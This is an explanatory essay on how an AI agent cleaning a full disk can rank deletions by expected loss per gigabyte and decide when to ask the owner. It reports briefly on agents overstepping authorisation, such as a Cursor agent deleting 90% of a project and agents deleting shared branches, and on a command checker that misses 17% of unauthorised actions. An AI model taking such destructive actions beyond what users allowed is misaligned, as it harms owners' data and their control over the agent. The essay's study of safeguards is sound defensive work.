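The extra protection didn't hinder routine work. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. The user had to step in an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 times without it.

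The test projects had at most 41 lines of code, so a missing README was easy to spot. But a list of changes from a real cleanup could include all 90,000 cache files in F. YoloFS is also better suited to catching accidents than bad judgement. An agent that has decided the virtual machine disk (A) is junk will expect to see A in the list of deleted files and take it as a sign of success.

A held-back deletion also frees no space until the user accepts it, because the real file stays on the disk. An agent might see no gain and delete more, as it might after deleting a log that a server still has open. Changing a large file can even use more space, because YoloFS first copies any existing file that a program opens for writing. If the agent started the virtual machine to see what was inside A, YoloFS might need to copy a 70 GB file on a nearly full disk.

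## How should an agent weigh size against the other factors?

An agent should delete the files that free the most space for the least expected loss, and it should ask before deleting anything that nobody could get back. On the example disk, this means deleting the model weights, the caches and the installer, but keeping the virtual machine disk that size-first ranking would delete.

### Loss per gigabyte

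The agent's task is to free a target amount of space at the lowest expected loss, which is the harm a deletion could cause, weighted by how likely that harm is. For each candidate, the agent estimates:

- *s*, the space that deleting it would free
- *p*, the chance that somebody will want it again
- *q*, the chance that they then can't restore it
- *r*, the cost of restoring it
- *L*, the loss if it is gone for good.

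The expected loss is then

*p*[(1 − *q*)*r* + *qL*].

Deleting a file causes a loss only if somebody wants it again. They then either restore it, at a loss of *r*, or do without it, at a loss of *L*. Dividing the expected loss by the file's size *s* in gigabytes gives the expected loss per gigabyte freed. The agent deletes the files with the lowest figures first and stops when it has freed enough space.

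A file's dates are evidence about *p*. How easily the file can be regenerated affects *q* and *r*, and a second good copy lowers *q*. Ownership matters because a colleague's need for the file counts as well as the user's. The cache rule GreedyDual-Size also divides cost by size, but it assumes the cache can fetch every object again, so it has no *q* or *L*.

Here is the calculation for four items on the example disk, in hours of the owner's time. The inputs are illustrative.

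| Item | *s* | *p* | *q* | *r* | *L* | Expected loss | Loss per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, virtual machine disk | 70 GB | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 | 200 | 18.1 | 0.26 |
| E, AI model weights | 26 GB | 0.6 | 0.01 | 1 | 20 | 0.71 | 0.027 |
| F, caches | 22 GB | 0.95 | 0.01 | 1 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.045 |
| G, installer | 6 GB | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.003 |

For A, the sum is 0.1 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 200) = 18.1 hours. Almost all of it comes from the small chance that somebody needs the work inside and can't recreate it.

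With a target of 50 GB, the agent deletes G, E and F. That frees 54 GB, with an expected loss of about 1.7 hours. Deleting A alone would free 70 GB, but the expected loss would be more than ten times as high.

The owner is far more likely to want the caches again (95%) than the virtual machine (10%), yet deleting the caches would do much less harm. An agent that considered only whether anyone would want each item again would delete the installer first and then A.

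### Files come whole

Ranking by loss per gigabyte doesn't always find the set of files that frees enough space with the least loss. The task is a version of the knapsack problem, a standard puzzle about choosing items under a limit. *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) explains that ranking by ratio gives the best answer if items can be split. *On Approximating (Sparse) Covering Integer Programs* (2018) uses the same kind of ranking, lowest ratio first, in a fast approximate method for reaching a required total.

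But deleting a tenth of a virtual machine disk would ruin the rest. Suppose an agent needs 8 GB and has two candidates:

- a 100 GB file with an expected loss of 10 hours, or 0.1 hours per gigabyte
- a 10 GB file with an expected loss of 2 hours, or 0.2 hours per gigabyte.

The ranking puts the 100 GB file first, so the agent loses an expected 10 hours when it could have lost 2.

On a short list, the agent can avoid this by comparing every combination, and the seven items on the example disk have only 128. On a longer list, it can at least review its choices and drop any it no longer needs. If the target were 45 GB, for instance, E and F would be enough, and the agent could keep the installer. Caches are the main exception, because an agent can usually delete part of a cache and leave the rest working.

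### One fact can reverse the ranking

The agent only needs estimates precise enough to tell which choice is better. With the other inputs unchanged, deleting A would be better only if losing it for good would take up less than about 18 hours of the owner's time, or if the chance of anyone wanting it again were below about 1%.

A backup could also change the answer. If the agent found a complete, current copy of A on another drive, *q* might fall to 0.01 and *r* to one hour. The expected loss would then be 0.1 × (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 200), or about 0.3 hours, and deleting only A, the largest file on the disk, would be better than deleting the other three. Spending ten minutes looking for a backup could therefore be more useful than refining the other estimates.

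The same sensitivity makes the formula dangerous. Suppose the agent mistakes A for an old test system and sets *L* at 10 hours instead of 200. The expected loss drops to 1 hour, or 0.014 hours per gigabyte, which moves A ahead of the weights and the caches. The agent would delete the installer and then A, including the client work.

The files that the agent has most seriously undervalued tend to move towards the top of the list, where it will delete them first, so these mistakes don't cancel out over many files. Dividing the estimated loss by size makes this worse for large files, because even a fairly high estimate looks small when spread over 70 GB.

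### When the target is 120 GB

Now suppose the user asks the agent to free 120 GB. Everything on the example disk except the virtual machine (A) and the family video (B) adds up to 119 GB, including the database that changed today. To reach the target by deletion alone, the agent would therefore have to remove the virtual machine or the video.

Deleting A along with the earlier three would free 124 GB, with an expected loss of 19.8 hours. That might be the option that loses the least, but most of the 19.8 hours depends on guesses about whether the owner still wants A and what it is worth. The owner may know both, so the agent should now ask.

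*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for when an agent should ask the user a question. The agent should ask if the expected improvement from acting after the answer, rather than acting now, outweighs the burden on the user of answering.

On the example disk, the owner might need two minutes to answer. There is a 90% chance that they will never want A again, in which case the agent can delete it without loss. Otherwise, they might spend an hour moving it to an external drive. Asking therefore reduces the expected loss on A from 18.1 hours to 0.1, though the real saving would be smaller because owners sometimes misjudge what they will need. With a target of 50 GB, the same answer could save at most 1.7 hours, so the agent could go ahead without it if the owner were away.

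Being 90% sure that nobody needs a file is enough to delete an installer without asking, but not a virtual machine. A rule that asks whenever confidence falls below a fixed level would be simpler, but it would treat both files the same way. Dong and colleagues tested their rule on tasks that included guessing animals and diagnosing illnesses, with a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. Without any tuning, their rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

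### Fixed gates instead of a formula

An alternative that avoids most of the guesswork is to rule out some files before considering size. The agent never deletes a file that is unique, in use or another person's without consent, however much space that would free. It uses size only to order the remaining files. Dynamo, the system that manages data for a CERN experiment, works much like this.

On the example disk, the gates protect A, B, the database (C) and the archive of an old laptop (D). The agent can delete only E, F and G, the same files the formula selects for a 50 GB target.

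Gates are most useful where putting a number on a loss makes little sense. An agent might guess a 50% chance that anybody will want the family video again, and judge its loss equivalent to losing 20 hours. The expected loss would then be 10 hours, or 0.21 hours per gigabyte. The agent would therefore delete the video before the virtual machine, which few parents would agree to even though the arithmetic is correct.

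Small risks of irreparable loss also add up when an agent repeats the same job. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, such an agent will almost certainly cause a catastrophe unless it keeps asking for help. If the helper's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often while its extra risk compared with the helper's approaches zero.

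One argument against strict gates is that they protect junk. A log full of one repeated error message is unique, and so is a crash dump, so a strict gate keeps both. Uniqueness is also rarely a plain yes or no, because an old backup might be unreadable. In the 120 GB example, the gates leave the agent 66 GB short.

Ordering the remaining files by size has a weakness too, because it ignores how long each file takes to replace. If the disk also held 40 GB of simulation output that took ten hours to produce, that output could pass the gates because the owner could run the simulation again. Ordering by size would then delete it before the model weights, which take an hour to restore.

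The two approaches work better together. An agent can use gates to determine which files it may delete without asking, then rank those files by loss per gigabyte. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith make a similar distinction. They generally favour judgement over rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation, but think rules make most sense when errors are very damaging, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. Permanently deleting someone's only copy of a file meets at least the first condition.

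Claude Code has a combination of this kind, called auto mode, in which a second AI model checks risky commands before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the checker has more than twenty rules about what to block, with some exceptions. In one example, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project's code), and the agent tries to delete branches from the shared server. The checker would block this because the request is vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

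The checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. An agent could make the same mistake with "Free up 120 GB" by treating general permission to delete something as permission to delete the virtual machine.

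### One question that people will read

Asking about every deletion doesn't protect the owner for long. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

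The testers weren't risking their own files, so they may have been less careful than real owners. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts with auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, a cleanup isn't safe if it relies on the owner to still be reading the prompts by the fiftieth one.

The prompts are often hard to judge because they typically show the command but not which files it will change. Zhong and colleagues found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files.

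Plans get more attention. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of single prompts. They may reject many of them for reasons that have nothing to do with safety, but the gap suggests that people do read plans. For a cleanup, this favours one grouped question that gives the contents, dates and known copies of each item. It might read:

> I've freed 54 GB by deleting caches, an installer and AI model weights, all of which you can download or rebuild. To reach 120 GB, I could move one of these to an external drive:
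>
> - The virtual machine disk (70 GB). It has a folder called "client work" and hasn't changed for 14 months. I found no backup.
> - The 2019 family video and the old laptop archive (78 GB together). I found no other copy of either.
>
> Which would you like me to move? If you don't reply, I'll leave them all where they are.

Grouping also risks asking the user for several decisions at once. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a user's attention an agent's questions take up, and gives lower scores to messages that bundle several questions. The example above contains several facts but asks for only one decision. A message that asked about the virtual machine, the browser cache and the backup settings would be harder to answer, and the user might just reply "yes".

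Zhang and colleagues also count a question as avoidable if the agent could find the answer itself. The agent can check whether a connected drive has a copy of A, but only the owner can judge whether the client might come back.

The experiments used simulated customers in four areas of customer service and shopping. Limiting agents to between one and three questions reduced the demand on customers' attention by 36–73%, while the agents kept 86–94% of the task score they achieved with unlimited questions. Agents that had used up their questions went ahead without asking, but in a disk cleanup, an agent in that position should leave the file alone.

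### Asking before it is too late

The right time to ask depends on what else the agent can do. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search for missing information, ask a person, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. They show that having other work can be a reason to ask sooner, because the agent can do that work while it waits. On the example disk, the agent can ask about A near the start and clear the caches while it waits. If it finds a good backup before the answer comes, it can withdraw the question.

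The agent can also use the model to decide when to stop searching. Suppose there's a 50% chance that a backup of A exists, and each search has an 80% chance of finding it if it does. The first search then has a 40% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 13% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 3% chance. After two failures, the agent should probably stop looking and rely on the owner.

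In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing part at different stages of the work. In one set of tasks with an unclear goal, the success rate (at least one success in three attempts) was 78% when the information arrived a tenth of the way through, 50% when it arrived at 30%, and about 39% when it arrived at 70%, which was no better than never receiving it. Supplying missing details about which data to use still helped until about halfway through.

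When the agents could choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Both models are about a year old. Timing matters even more for deletion, because an answer that would have saved 18 hours can become useless after a single command.

An agent may also fail to notice that it should ask. Ji and colleagues found that agents asked more often when an instruction didn't identify its target, but hardly more often when a mistake would do more damage. Danger alone doesn't give an agent an obvious question to ask, as an unclear target does. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary agents generally asked fewer questions when they had more time to reason. Asking before permanently deleting a unique file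 should therefore be a fixed rule rather than something an agent has to remember.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) tells models more broadly to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask as appropriate. Deleting A depends on such an assumption, but clearing a cache that rebuilds itself mostly doesn't.

An agent can ask fewer questions as it learns about its owner. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that acts normally when a situation is close to one it has already asked about, and asks for help when it isn't. If the owner has said that downloaded installers can always be deleted, the agent needn't ask about the next one. But permission to delete one old virtual machine is little evidence that the owner would agree to delete another with different work inside.

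### Steps the owner can undo

Sometimes it is better to act first and let the user correct the result. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant that compares the value of asking with the value of acting. In a test of household planning, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering test where simulated users could easily correct a wrong answer, it often calculated that asking first had no benefit.

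A deletion is open to correction only while the file still exists somewhere, and keeping the file takes up space:

| Step | Space freed on the full disk | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trash or Recycle Bin | None until someone empties it | Emptying it is usually final |
| Quarantine folder on the same disk | None until someone deletes the contents | Programs may not find the file |
| Compression | Varies, with very little for most video | Needs room for both versions at first |
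| Moving to another drive | Up to the file's allocated size | A drive, copying time and a check |
| Verified upload | Up to the file's allocated size | Upload time, online storage and a check |

The trash is also less dependable for large files. Windows offers to permanently delete a file that is too big for the Recycle Bin. The usual Linux and macOS delete command, `rm`, bypasses the trash for files of any size.

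Quarantine can still be useful as a test. If the agent moves A to another folder and a virtual machine then fails to start, something depended on A, and the agent can quickly move it back. A short test will miss rare uses, though. If somebody needs a file at random times, about once a year, they have only an 8% chance of looking for it during a 30-day quarantine.

Compressing a file means writing the smaller version before deleting the original. If A shrank from 70 GB to 35 GB, the agent would first need 35 GB of free space. It could get that space by clearing the caches, weights and installer. Compressing A would then bring the total gain to 89 GB, still short of 120 GB, and the owner would have to unpack A before using it.

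Moving A to an external drive reaches the target. At 100 megabytes a second, copying its 70 GB takes about 12 minutes, plus the time to check the copy. But A has gaps that take up no space on the original disk, and some copying tools and drive formats fill them in, so the copy might need 120 GB on the external drive.

Uploading is slower, and the 48 GB family video would take more than five hours at 20 megabits a second. The agent must then check that the online copy matches the original and that deleting the local file won't also delete the online one, as can happen in a synchronised folder.

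Dynamo uses a similar method when protected data fills a site. Iiyama and colleagues describe a part of the system that looks for data with only one copy and proposes copying it to a second site. Once the new copy exists, the first site can free the space.

### Does caution make the agent useless?

Someone who wants 120 GB freed and gets only 54 GB and a question may feel that they could have done the job themselves. An agent that refuses to delete anything doesn't help with a full disk, and Askell and Carlsmith write that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'".

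The caution proposed here is much less of a burden than that. With a target of 50 GB, the agent finishes without asking anything. With a target of 120 GB, it frees 54 GB straight away and asks one question. If 100 owners each spent two minutes answering, the total would be a little over three hours. The expected loss from deleting A from all 100 disks without asking would be 1,810 hours.

A blocked action needn't end the job. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent receives the reason for a block and looks for a safer way to continue, so a mistaken block usually means one more attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to the user.

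The objection is stronger when nobody is available and the full disk is already causing harm. A database that can't write may stop taking orders, so the harm from freeing too little space grows by the hour. Even then, the agent can start with the items that are least harmful to delete. Clearing 22 GB of caches might keep the server running until morning, when somebody can decide about the rest.

Caution can also backfire if it gets in the way of routine work. Zhong and colleagues describe a user of the code editor Cursor who turned off its delete protection so that an agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. If the protection had let the agent delete verified duplicates and nothing else, the user would have had less reason to turn it off.
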